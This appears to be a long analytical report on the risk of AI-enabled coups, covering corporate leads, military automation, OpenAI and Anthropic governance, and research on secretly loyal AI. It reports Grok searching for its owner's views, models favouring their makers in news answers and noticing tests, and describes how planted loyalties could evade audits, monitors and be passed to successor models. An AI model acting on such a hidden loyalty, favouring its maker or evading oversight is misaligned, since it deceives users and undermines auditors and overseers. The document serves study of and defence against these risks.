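Forethought says that coups are possible even with several similarly capable AI companies, but considers the risk much higher with only one. A president could demand loyal robots in either case, but a company's leaders depend far more on having a lead over other companies. To hide an AI's loyalty to them, they have to be ahead of the auditors, who might be using a rival's AI. Hacking the armed forces requires a similar lead over the people defending the military's systems.

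No company had such a lead in late 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the frontier, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only months behind. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI may have had slightly more computing power than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could be reversed. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, but its spending on computing has since grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI.

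The leading companies do not fully control their computers either. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent capacity from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The cloud company, which in Google's case is also a competitor, might switch off the computers if a chief executive tried to use them to seize a state.

Public comparisons might understate the gap between companies, since they have stronger models than the ones they release. But current evidence suggests that no company has a commanding lead, and anyone who finds the company routes plausible has to explain how a company would gain one.

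### How automated research could widen a lead

The usual explanation is that AI takes over AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality about threefold each year. At that rate, a company with a six-month lead has algorithms about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's, and the rival could make up the difference by using more chips.

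If the leader's AIs double the speed of its research for six months before the follower can do the same, the leader completes a year's worth of progress in that time, which triples the efficiency of its algorithms. If they make its research ten times as fast, it completes five years' worth, and its algorithms become 243 times as efficient. The follower will struggle to make up for that with more chips. The leader also has better AI researchers by this point, so it may keep extending its lead even after the follower automates its own research.

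METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast in autumn 2026 as a year earlier, so the smaller speed-up is no longer hypothetical, but the tenfold one remains a guess. Research needs computing power for experiments, which more artificial researchers can't replace, and the easiest improvements may run out. Rivals can also steal the leader's methods or hire people who know them. If several companies automate their research within weeks of one another, they may all speed up without the gaps between them changing much.

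A government could create a lead much faster than research could. In AI 2027, the President gives one company half the world's AI computing power by ordering its rivals to sell. Forethought warns that a single national project would leave nobody else with enough skill to check its AIs. A country might accept this because it feared a foreign rival or wanted to end a dangerous race between its own companies.

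### Restricted releases in 2026

Exclusive access can also begin as a precaution. In 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. At first only the company's staff and a few customers could use it. Anthropic then started Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that run important computer systems, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could fix flaws before other developers built similar models.

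Forethought had recommended something close to this a year earlier. It argued that giving everyone a dangerous capability helps terrorists, that giving it to only one actor creates the greatest risk of a coup, and that sharing it with several independent organisations and monitoring their use reduces both risks. By this standard, Glasswing was better than keeping the model inside the company, especially since one of the partners was a direct competitor.

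But Anthropic also decided which organisations were important and trustworthy enough, without any agreed public rules. Commentators in 2026 generally thought the company had behaved responsibly, but worried about a less responsible one in the same position. A chief executive who wanted exclusive access could announce that a model was too dangerous to release, share it with nobody, and look cautious. Outsiders could judge the claim only if someone independent had tested the model.

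Insiders can still have access to more AI abilities than the public after a model is released. In November Anthropic said that its newest Mythos and the generally available Claude Fable 5.2 were the same underlying model. Fable has stronger safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and organisations in those fields can apply for Mythos. The public gets most of the model's abilities, but not the hacking skills that matter most for one of the routes to a coup that Forethought describes.

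### A company has no army

Companies do not command soldiers, which is the most obvious reason to doubt that one could stage a coup. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Davidson whether any arms manufacturer had ever used its own fighter planes to take power. Davidson knew of none and suggested two reasons. The planes need crews, who are trained by the military and committed to the rule of law, and a country buys from several manufacturers, which would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would need no crews, and if one company's AI designed most of them, manufacturers would not have to conspire.

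Davidson adds that a coup can succeed with a small part of the armed forces, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. In Singh's account, soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they support whichever side they expect to win. Plotters capture a radio station and some important buildings, then announce that the army is behind them. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers start to back them. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 percent of military AIs were secretly loyal to the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

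This seems more convincing for a general than for a chief executive. Soldiers can easily believe that the army supports one of its own commanders, and they have no way to poll one another secretly to check. A technology executive whose drones had just appeared in the capital would look more like an invader, and the rest of the army would know to oppose him. He might need a much larger force than Singh's plotters did, or a respected officer to speak for him, but that officer would be an accomplice who could reveal the plot.

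Davidson also points out that hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than a company's main model, would run the military's hundreds of kinds of equipment. The company would need hidden control over enough of these systems while contractors examined the designs and the military looked for foreign sabotage. He says this may be too hard.

### Rivals and the state would respond

If many people have powerful AI, they can use it to resist anyone who tries to take over. A state can also arrest executives, seize data centres and cut off their electricity. Davidson accepts this in general, but his argument depends on cases where one side has an advantage. A company with exclusive access has better AI than its opponents. A head of state decides which software runs on the army's robots, so opponents can't install their own.

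In the build-up scenario, the government acts too late, when the company already has the factories and robots to defend itself. Forethought argues that AI would make such a build-up faster and easier to hide, because no human workers would be there to report it. Such secrecy is plausible for a weapons design, but less plausible for an industrial base worth trillions of dollars, which needs land, electricity and raw materials.

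People would notice the factories, so the scenario is most plausible if the government sees them and does not object. It might welcome the tax revenue, or want the robots for its competition with China. Governments have often found it difficult to restrain ordinary companies, and officials would then have to decide to restrain one that the economy increasingly depended on and that had done nothing obviously wrong.

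### Armed forces adopt new technology slowly

Three of the four military routes require armed forces to use fully autonomous weapons on a large scale. Armed forces are cautious about such systems and have good reasons to care who can command them. Forethought expects competition to overcome much of this caution. If AI researchers produce new weapons at an unprecedented rate, a country that takes ten years to test each one will fall behind. During a crisis, leaders may regard a poorly tested system as less dangerous than losing a war, and may dismiss warnings about coups as speculation.

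Davidson also discussed rapid military automation in the Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments* (2025). The US scenario he described to AXRP begins as tension with China rises. The president says that drones have never checked whether an order is legal, so the new ones shouldn't either. Critics point out that this would let him stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to push the policy through.

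If the military adopted AI slowly, a democracy would still have time to find flaws and write better rules. Slow adoption would help less against a secret loyalty, because the company could have planted it in its own AIs years before the military bought anything. Those AIs could then help design the weapons and prepare them for inspection. Careful procurement therefore protects a country only if someone has also checked the AIs that helped design the weapons.

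A company might also slow down for fear that its own AI would betray it. Davidson agrees that this offers some hope, but he expects companies to spread their AIs widely anyway because they will not worry enough about this.

### How worried experts are

Davidson told AXRP that he ranked AI-enabled coups as the second most important danger of AI, after a takeover by AI itself. He put them ahead of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, though he had not studied the comparison in depth. Few people want to kill everyone, and governments can try to keep AI away from those who do, but many people want more power, and some of them will be in charge of the AI.

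A broader group of experts shares some of this concern. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. When asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most, 23.5 percent of the experts included power centralisation. The only risk chosen more often was weapons and cyberattacks, at 26.8 percent.

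The experts who rated power centralisation in detail gave it an average 18 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent. The survey's definition covers any concentration of power and resources through AI that leads to unfair benefits and greater inequality, so the 18 percent is not an estimate of the chance of a coup. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, irreversible authoritarian rule, or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, the last of which would not require a coup.

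The experts were also pessimistic in general, giving 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, so the ranking is more informative than the percentage. It shows that concern about concentrated power extends well beyond Forethought, though many participants may have been thinking of monopolies rather than robot armies.

The experts' estimate for power centralisation fell from 18 to 11 percent when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Their estimate for competition between AI developers fell further, from 17 to 7 percent. One participant said power centralisation might be so persistent because the organisations that develop AI are often in the best position to benefit from it, and technical measures alone can do little about that.

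## Hidden loyalty in existing AI systems: Grok 4 and the experiments

Secret loyalty is the only one of the conditions Forethought thinks could lead to a coup that testers can look for in chatbots people already use. The closest public cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In each case, outsiders could see that something was wrong well before they could tell whether anyone had intended it.

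### The changes to Grok's instructions

Developers steer a chatbot partly through its system prompt, text the model receives before every conversation. Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed Grok's system prompt. That day, the chatbot kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people on Musk's social network X asked it about baseball, video games or the new name of a streaming service. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck posted a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got a reply about attacks on white farmers (Newsday, 2025). The replies echoed opinions that Musk, who was born in South Africa, often posts.

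xAI said an employee had made an unauthorised change that told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The employee had got around the company's review process and broken its policies. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review process and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

xAI had given a similar explanation in February, after users found a line in the prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone. This is closer to loyalty than the South Africa episode because the instruction protected two particular people, but it wasn't hidden, since anyone could read it. If xAI's explanations are right, one employee could change what a widely used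 chatbot told the public about the company's owner.

Publishing the prompt makes this kind of change easy to catch but doesn't reveal changes to the model itself. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions April tests in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had stayed the same. The Decoder suspects xAI was also using other controls, such as further training. An ordinary model update might have had the same effect, and outsiders had no way to check which explanation was right.

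### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within two days users noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. Willison asked for a one-word answer on whom Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Its written reasoning, which Willison could read, mentioned checking whether Musk's views could guide the answer.

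The behaviour was inconsistent. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok gave a long comparison of both sides' arguments despite the one-word limit. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar searches on abortion and immigration, but none when someone asked about the best type of mango.

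The system prompt did not tell Grok to do this, and it told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the model could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner, and so looked for his views when asked for its opinion. xAI gave much the same explanation a few days later. It added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model.

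### What counts as a secret loyalty

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a specific actor's interests without the knowledge of those who operate, audit or use it. That actor could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. Their summary of the work, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally.

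On the known facts, neither the May event nor the July one meets this definition. In May an employee changed the prompt on purpose, but it isn't known whom, if anyone, the employee was acting for. Repeating a person's opinions about South Africa also doesn't obviously advance that person's interests. In July Grok clearly favored Musk's opinions, but there is no evidence that anyone at xAI wanted this, and users could see the searches. Grok's occasional searches for its own past statements also fit xAI's explanation. They suggest that Grok was unsure what its opinions were supposed to be, rather than working for Musk. But people who can't see how xAI trained Grok can't rule out that something in the training encouraged it to search for Musk's opinions.

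Kwon and colleagues describe secret loyalties along two dimensions. Activation breadth is the range of situations in which the loyalty affects what the model does. A model with a narrow loyalty might act on it only when a particular password appears, whereas a model with a broad one looks for ways to help its principal in every conversation. Action space breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do. It might always take the same action, or it might work out what would help the principal most and do that.

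If we treat Grok 4's habit as a loyalty, it falls between narrow and broad on activation. It needed no password and affected many political topics, but it depended on how the user worded the question. On action it is near the narrow end, because Grok only looked up an opinion and relied on it. Agent-4 in Kastner's story is at the broad end of both dimensions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, judged early in the year that existing models lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for somebody in this way, but might gain them soon.

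### Models that go easy on their makers

A model can also favour its maker too slightly for any single user to notice. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 of the companies' models 25 kinds of question about the stories. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was.

Some companies have worse scandals than others, and some models are harsher critics in general, so a simple average would be misleading. The analysis therefore estimates how much each model, story, question and judge tends to raise or lower the score, then checks whether any difference remains when a model discusses its own maker. A result of 0 means no favouritism, while 1 would mean that a model gives entirely favourable answers about its own company and entirely unfavourable ones about every other.

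| Company | Estimated favouritism |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 |
| Meta | −0.003 |
| Google | −0.011 |

The first four results are far too large to be chance, and the other three cannot be distinguished from zero. The numbers look small, but a usable chatbot could never score close to 1, because it would have to praise its maker however bad the story was. In one of the most extreme answers, Claude Opus 4.7 read about a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem, and advised the user not to change anything significant.

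Finke and Casper can't tell why this happens, and suggest three explanations. The first is that a company might have wanted it. Finke and Casper point out that Claude's constitution says Claude should be careful about harming Anthropic's reputation, although that passage is about harm from Claude's own actions, not about defending the company against the news. The favouritism could also be a side effect, for example of training on text by employees who like their employer. Or the model might have come to treat its maker's reputation as worth protecting without anyone steering it that way. Only the first would be a secret loyalty in Kwon and colleagues' sense, but the scores would look the same in all three cases.

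At each of the four companies, the newest model was the least partial. Developers may be getting better at reducing partiality, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. In at least 23 answers, two Claude models raised the possibility that they were being tested, usually when the question concerned events too recent for them to know of. One suggested that the user might be checking whether it would believe fabricated documents that made Anthropic look bad. None of the models suggested that the questions came from a systematic experiment.

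### Searching for a goal that someone has hidden

Nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok has a hidden loyalty. Researchers can get around this problem by hiding a goal in a model themselves and asking others to find it. Anthropic did this with teams of auditors in a 2025 experiment called *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, an essay that compares planted loyalties with goals that arise by accident, reports that auditors identified the objective after finding the training data that had implanted it. Asking such a model about its goals is less reliable. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites the same experiment as evidence that direct questioning has "mixed success" when auditors have a realistic level of access.

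In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) similarly found that testers who could only question a model mostly missed loyalties confined to certain situations. Inspecting the training data worked much better.

This is encouraging for a company that wants to check its own models, but less so for a customer, a regulator or a rival, who normally doesn't have the data. Inspecting the data is not a complete check either, since Kwon and colleagues warn that harmless-looking data can also change a model's behaviour.

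Researchers could also look inside a model for signs that it gives one person special weight, but every model contains a lot of information about famous people, which may be hard to distinguish from loyalty. Monitoring a model in use could limit a loyal one to subtle, low-stakes favours, unless whoever planted the loyalty also tampered with the monitor. Banerjee and Aarne sort the defences into four groups: securing the systems used to train models, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and monitoring it in use. They consider all four significantly underdeveloped and doubt that the market alone will pay for the missing work.

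### Three conditions for a catastrophe

Dave Banerjee argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that hidden loyalty would become truly dangerous only if three conditions held at the same time.

The loyalty has to turn out as its principal intended, and training can have unexpected results. In one experiment, researchers trained models on insecure code, and the models began giving malicious answers that had nothing to do with code, such as that AIs should enslave humans. A dictator who wanted a chatbot to be slightly kinder about his country might get one that praised dictators everywhere, which people would notice. But Banerjee sees little evidence that this will stop anyone, because the loyalties that researchers have planted so far mostly behaved as intended.

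The AI also has to keep the loyalty hidden. Human spies can think in private, write secret notes and meet their contacts unobserved. Banerjee compares a closely monitored AI to a spy permanently connected to a brain scanner, with a team watching for suspicious thoughts. This monitoring gives developers an initial advantage, but they may lose it. The UK AI Security Institute's findings from December suggest that models are becoming harder to monitor, and Banerjee expects that a superintelligence might get past any monitoring.

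Finally, an AI's loyalty matters only if the AI is capable enough and people use it in the right places. Banerjee names three abilities, any of which might be enough: automating AI research, superhuman persuasion, and control of robots or other physical systems. He regards persuasion as the most speculative and expects physical control to take longest. He worries most about AI research because he expects it to come first. Claude's growing share of Anthropic's research suggests that this ability was developing quickly but not yet complete.

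### Passing loyalty to the next model

AI research matters so much because an AI that trains its successors can give them its own loyalty. The principal then has to act only once, as in Forethought's story about Nathan Reeves. Banerjee expects a secretly loyal AI to behave well for a long time, because its best strategy is to make sure its successors share its loyalty and wait until they have real power.

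This also makes the plot harder to trace. An investigator who examined the fifth generation would find that an AI had trained it, and might have to go back years to find a person who gave the order.

But an AI could fail to pass its loyalty on to its successor. If each generation had a 90 percent chance of passing it on exactly as intended, the chance of it surviving five transfers would be about 59 percent. Nobody knows the real figure, and a more capable AI might do better. A successor could still be unsafe after a failed transfer, since it might have a distorted version of the goal that serves nobody. Because companies keep training their models after release, the loyalty also has to survive ordinary updates by engineers who don't know it is there.

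### Is secret loyalty easier to stop than accidental misalignment?

Banerjee thinks so, for five reasons. He doesn't claim it is easy, and he is not confident that companies are taking the necessary precautions.

The most concrete reason is that auditors know roughly what to look for. A planted loyalty has to be to someone, and few people are in a position to plant one, whereas an AI that goes wrong by accident could end up with almost any goal. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals: senior officials in hostile states, senior officials in the United States and allied countries, and the leaders of AI companies. Adding every insider with access to the training systems brings the total to between 500 and 2,000. Auditors could test whether a model treats each person on the list differently from comparable people.

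A short list also keeps false alarms manageable. If a test wrongly flagged one innocent name in twenty, 25 names would produce about one false alarm per model, but 2,000 names would produce about a hundred. The larger difficulty is that a competent plotter would expect the obvious tests and prepare the model for them.

A second reason is that the plotter will have to tell an AI researcher what to do in fairly plain language, since Banerjee expects that planting a sophisticated loyalty will be too hard for one person without AI help. Defenders can then concentrate on what people write to AIs and worry less about what the AIs are doing. A chief executive's messages will stay about as readable as they are now, even though an AI's work may become too complicated for anyone to follow. This seems right as long as the logs are complete. Reading messages won't reveal a loyalty that a model has inherited,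 however, because nobody has to send another message.

Banerjee also argues that models from different companies can check each other. If all AI companies use similar methods, their models might fail in similar ways, but a person who corrupts one company's model has probably not corrupted the others. In a modest example of such a check, Finke and Casper could detect that xAI's models were lenient about xAI only because they had other companies' models to compare them with.

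Another reason is that defenders need to catch each plotter only once. The company can then dismiss the person, prosecutors can bring charges, and other companies can refuse to hire them. Fixing one accidentally misaligned model doesn't ensure that the next will be aligned, because the same training process may go wrong again. The threat of punishment may also deter people from trying, although foreign governments are harder to punish.

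The last reason is the weakest, as Banerjee acknowledges. Defenders with as much skill and computing power as the plotter could repeat the plotter's method on their own model, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. The plotter also needs a way to check that instilling the loyalty worked, and defenders might discover and use it too. But nobody has shown that every method leaves a recognisable trace, and a plotter who knows how the auditors work can keep adjusting the model until it passes.

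### When the suspect runs the company

Two of these reasons largely fail if the plotter is the chief executive. Reading the messages that people send to AIs works only if the company records them all and somebody independent reads them. Kastner's executive gives his order to a private model that keeps no logs. Real executives may not have such a model, but they can usually decide what their company records. Kwon and colleagues recommend that developers by default trust nobody, explicitly including executives, with access to the training systems.

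Catching the plotter once also means little if the people who find the evidence work for the plotter, because they can resign or talk to the press but can't dismiss their own boss. The evidence may not be conclusive either. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* argues that a model could become loyal to its maker's chief executive by accident, perhaps because loyalty to one's creator is common in the stories it learns from, and that Grok 4 may have been something like this. The more prominent a person is in the training data, the weaker a model's loyalty to them is as evidence that someone planted it. Auditors who found a model loyal to an obscure engineer would have good reason to suspect the engineer, but a famous chief executive could plausibly say that nobody had planned it. That would be harder to believe if the loyalty seemed designed to escape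 detection.

The short list of principals still helps, since the chief executive would be near the top of it. But the company's own auditors might be reluctant to test for loyalty to the chief executive, and a chief executive who knew about the test could interfere. Comparison with other companies' models is the method least affected by this problem, because the chief executive doesn't control those models. Outsiders can compare public versions without permission, as Finke and Casper did. For models that only the company's staff can use, they need the company's consent or a law that gives them access.

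### When no rival is close

If one company gained a large lead, there would be no independent models able to check its own. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will eventually pull ahead, so doesn't consider cross-checking a complete solution. No company had such a lead in late 2026, so cross-checking was still possible. A large lead would also stop defenders from relying on studying the plotter's method, because those outside the company would no longer have comparable skill or computing power. The list of suspects would still be short, but a much more capable model might recognise and defeat every test, as Agent-5 does when rival companies examine it in Kastner's story.

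A technical gap matters least when inspectors are checking records of human orders. They can understand those orders without a superintelligence, but they need the complete logs and the authority to read them. If the suspect is the chief executive of a dominant company, that authority would have to come from someone the chief executive can't overrule.

Kwon and colleagues advise governments to buy AI from several companies and to get their testing tools from someone other than the developer they are testing. A government can follow this advice only while there are several companies to choose from, and in AI 2027's slowdown ending and Kastner's story, mergers remove that choice.

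## Who can overrule the leaders from inside: OpenAI and Anthropic

Kastner's chief executive succeeds partly because nobody in his company can stop him in time. Real AI companies have directors, shareholders and employees who might be able to stop theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most useful cases because the founders of both worried early on that a few people might misuse advanced AI, and designed their governance with that in mind. Neither company has a superintelligence yet, but both have already had to decide who has final authority.

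### The 2017 emails about an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. According to a timeline it later published, its founders had realised by early 2017 that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans, would take billions of dollars of computing power. A charity would struggle to raise that much, so they discussed setting up a for-profit company and argued about who would run it.

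On 20 September 2017 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He called the negotiation the highest-stakes conversation he and Brockman had ever taken part in (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). They told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (ABC News, *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil over avoiding AI 'dictatorship'*). Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they replied that his conduct in the negotiation suggested otherwise.

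Musk feared that Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, might create an AGI dictatorship. In the emails collected in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever and Brockman share this fear, and conclude that OpenAI should not adopt a structure that would let Musk become the dictator instead. They also had doubts about Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes them asking whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.

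Their argument does not depend on Musk's motives, because a structure that nobody can abuse is safe whatever the founder wants. But somebody still has to run the company. Altman eventually became chief executive, and the nonprofit's board kept the power to dismiss him.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI later created a for-profit arm, but the nonprofit's board controlled it. Investors such as Microsoft had put in billions of dollars but could not vote for directors. On paper, this was a stronger check than most companies have, because a few people with no duty to maximise profits could remove the chief executive whenever they lost confidence in him.

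The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, wrote on X within days that he deeply regretted his part in it. According to Fortune (2023), the board gave only vague reasons, and prominent investors were soon asking in public what Sutskever had seen.

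The board's legal power to fire Altman worked as designed, and no court overturned the decision. But the directors couldn't make anyone work for his successor. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, so the directors risked controlling a company with almost no employees. They also explained so little that employees had no reason to side with them.

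Altman's dismissal is weaker evidence against internal checks than it first appears. An independent review later found that the board dismissed him because of a breakdown in trust, not over concern about AI safety. Nobody has shown that he was trying to seize anything, and the directors may have made a bad decision that the employees corrected. But a board that had caught a chief executive planting a secret loyalty in the company's AI would have faced the same problem, at least until it could publish convincing evidence.

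If AI did most of the work, a board could dismiss a popular chief executive and keep the company running without the staff, as long as the AI obeyed the board. If the AI instead treated the chief executive's orders as the company's, the chief executive could ignore both the board and the staff.

### OpenAI's conditions since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares. Because state attorneys general supervise charities, the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the change before it went ahead. OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general under which the foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, whatever the other shareholders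 want.

The memorandum also covers the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which, Stokel-Walker explains, can require changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. So the committee has explicit power to overrule Altman on releases, which the 2023 board could do only by dismissing him.

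It is hard to judge how independent the committee would be in a dispute. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that outsiders can't easily tell how well such a company is governed because it has to publish so little. OpenAI has responded to the worry about overlap by having the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who proposed the definition of intent alignment and joined in September 2026, also serves only on the foundation's board, though he is a non-voting observer on the business's board.

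The power to halt releases protects the public from a product that helps terrorists or behaves erratically, but it does little against an executive who can use a powerful model privately and doesn't want to release it. Halting a release could even make things worse, because only people inside the company would then have access to the model. To stop the chief executive in Kastner's scenario, the committee would need authority over how the company trains and uses its models internally, as well as over what it sells.

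### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses directors

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation, but its founders thought this was not enough. As Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains, that legal form lets directors weigh the public interest, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In 2023 the company therefore created a special shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five people with no financial interest in Anthropic. The trust holds a class of stock whose only power is to elect directors. The number of board seats it can fill has grown in stages to four of seven.

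Anthropic's board chose the first trustees after a year-long search. One of them was Christiano, who has served on the oversight bodies of both companies. Since then, trustees have chosen their own successors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that they do this by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. It also reports that trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. In November 2026, one of the five positions was vacant. The four trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

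All four have distinguished careers, but none is known for work on AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Against a takeover by insiders, experience in governance may be more useful than expertise in AI. A former central banker doesn't have to understand neural networks to see that a chief executive is withholding information from the board. But the trustees would depend on others to tell them whether a model had a hidden loyalty. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, calls selecting five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

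The trustees can't give anyone at Anthropic an order. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the company's filing expressly denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Their influence comes from the directors they choose and the advice they give. To stop a chief executive, they would first have to learn that something was wrong and agree on it. They would then need at least four directors to vote for dismissal, and might have to replace some directors to get those votes. That might take weeks, whereas Kastner's executive needs only one conversation with an AI to plant the loyalty.

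The trust does get advance notice of some events. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives the example of Anthropic transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Retraining an internal model to favour one person would be more serious, but it probably wouldn't look like a corporate transaction, and nobody planning it would notify the trust.

The same post describes how an empty board seat weakened the trust in 2026. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. That exception presumably would have kept him from blocking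 his own dismissal, but he could have decided most other disputed questions even if all three of the trust's directors opposed him.

### What the 2026 share offering changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Before that, its leaders had never held extra voting power, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that companies file with US regulators before going public, sets out five classes of stock:

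| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, employees and founders | General matters, with 49.9 percent of the vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1 percent of the vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters | No |
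| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The founders' single share lets them elect the three directors the trust does not choose and decide almost every other shareholder vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's ordinary holding at about 240 million shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would reduce their stake to about 2 percent but leave their voting majority intact.

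Ordinary shareholders are a crude check on a company's leaders. In most listed companies, a large investor who found evidence of serious abuse could campaign to replace the board. At Anthropic, such a campaign could not win without the founders' support. The company's reason is that investors might otherwise push it to put profit ahead of safety. That danger is real, but the arrangement also protects the founders from investors whose accusations against them are correct.

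No single founder controls the special share. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. A chief executive who wanted to use it would have to persuade at least three of the other six founders. That is a better safeguard than the arrangement at some technology companies, where one person holds most of the votes, and it resembles the slowdown ending of AI 2027, in which ambitious colleagues restrain one another. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days.

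KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that the board is then due to split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so that a hostile buyer can't replace all the directors at once. Staggered terms would also slow down shareholders who wanted to remove directors for protecting a bad chief executive.

### The one seat that employees can decide

The trust has four board seats and the founders have three, so the trust should win any contest over the board, but its control of one of its seats is limited. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), when the trust picks a director for this seat, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision. The company's employees then vote on it.

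Suppose the director in that seat sides with the founders in a dispute over the chief executive. The trust decides to remove the director, the committee refuses, and the employees back the committee. The founders' three directors and this fourth one now form a majority, and the trust's other three can't dismiss anyone. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

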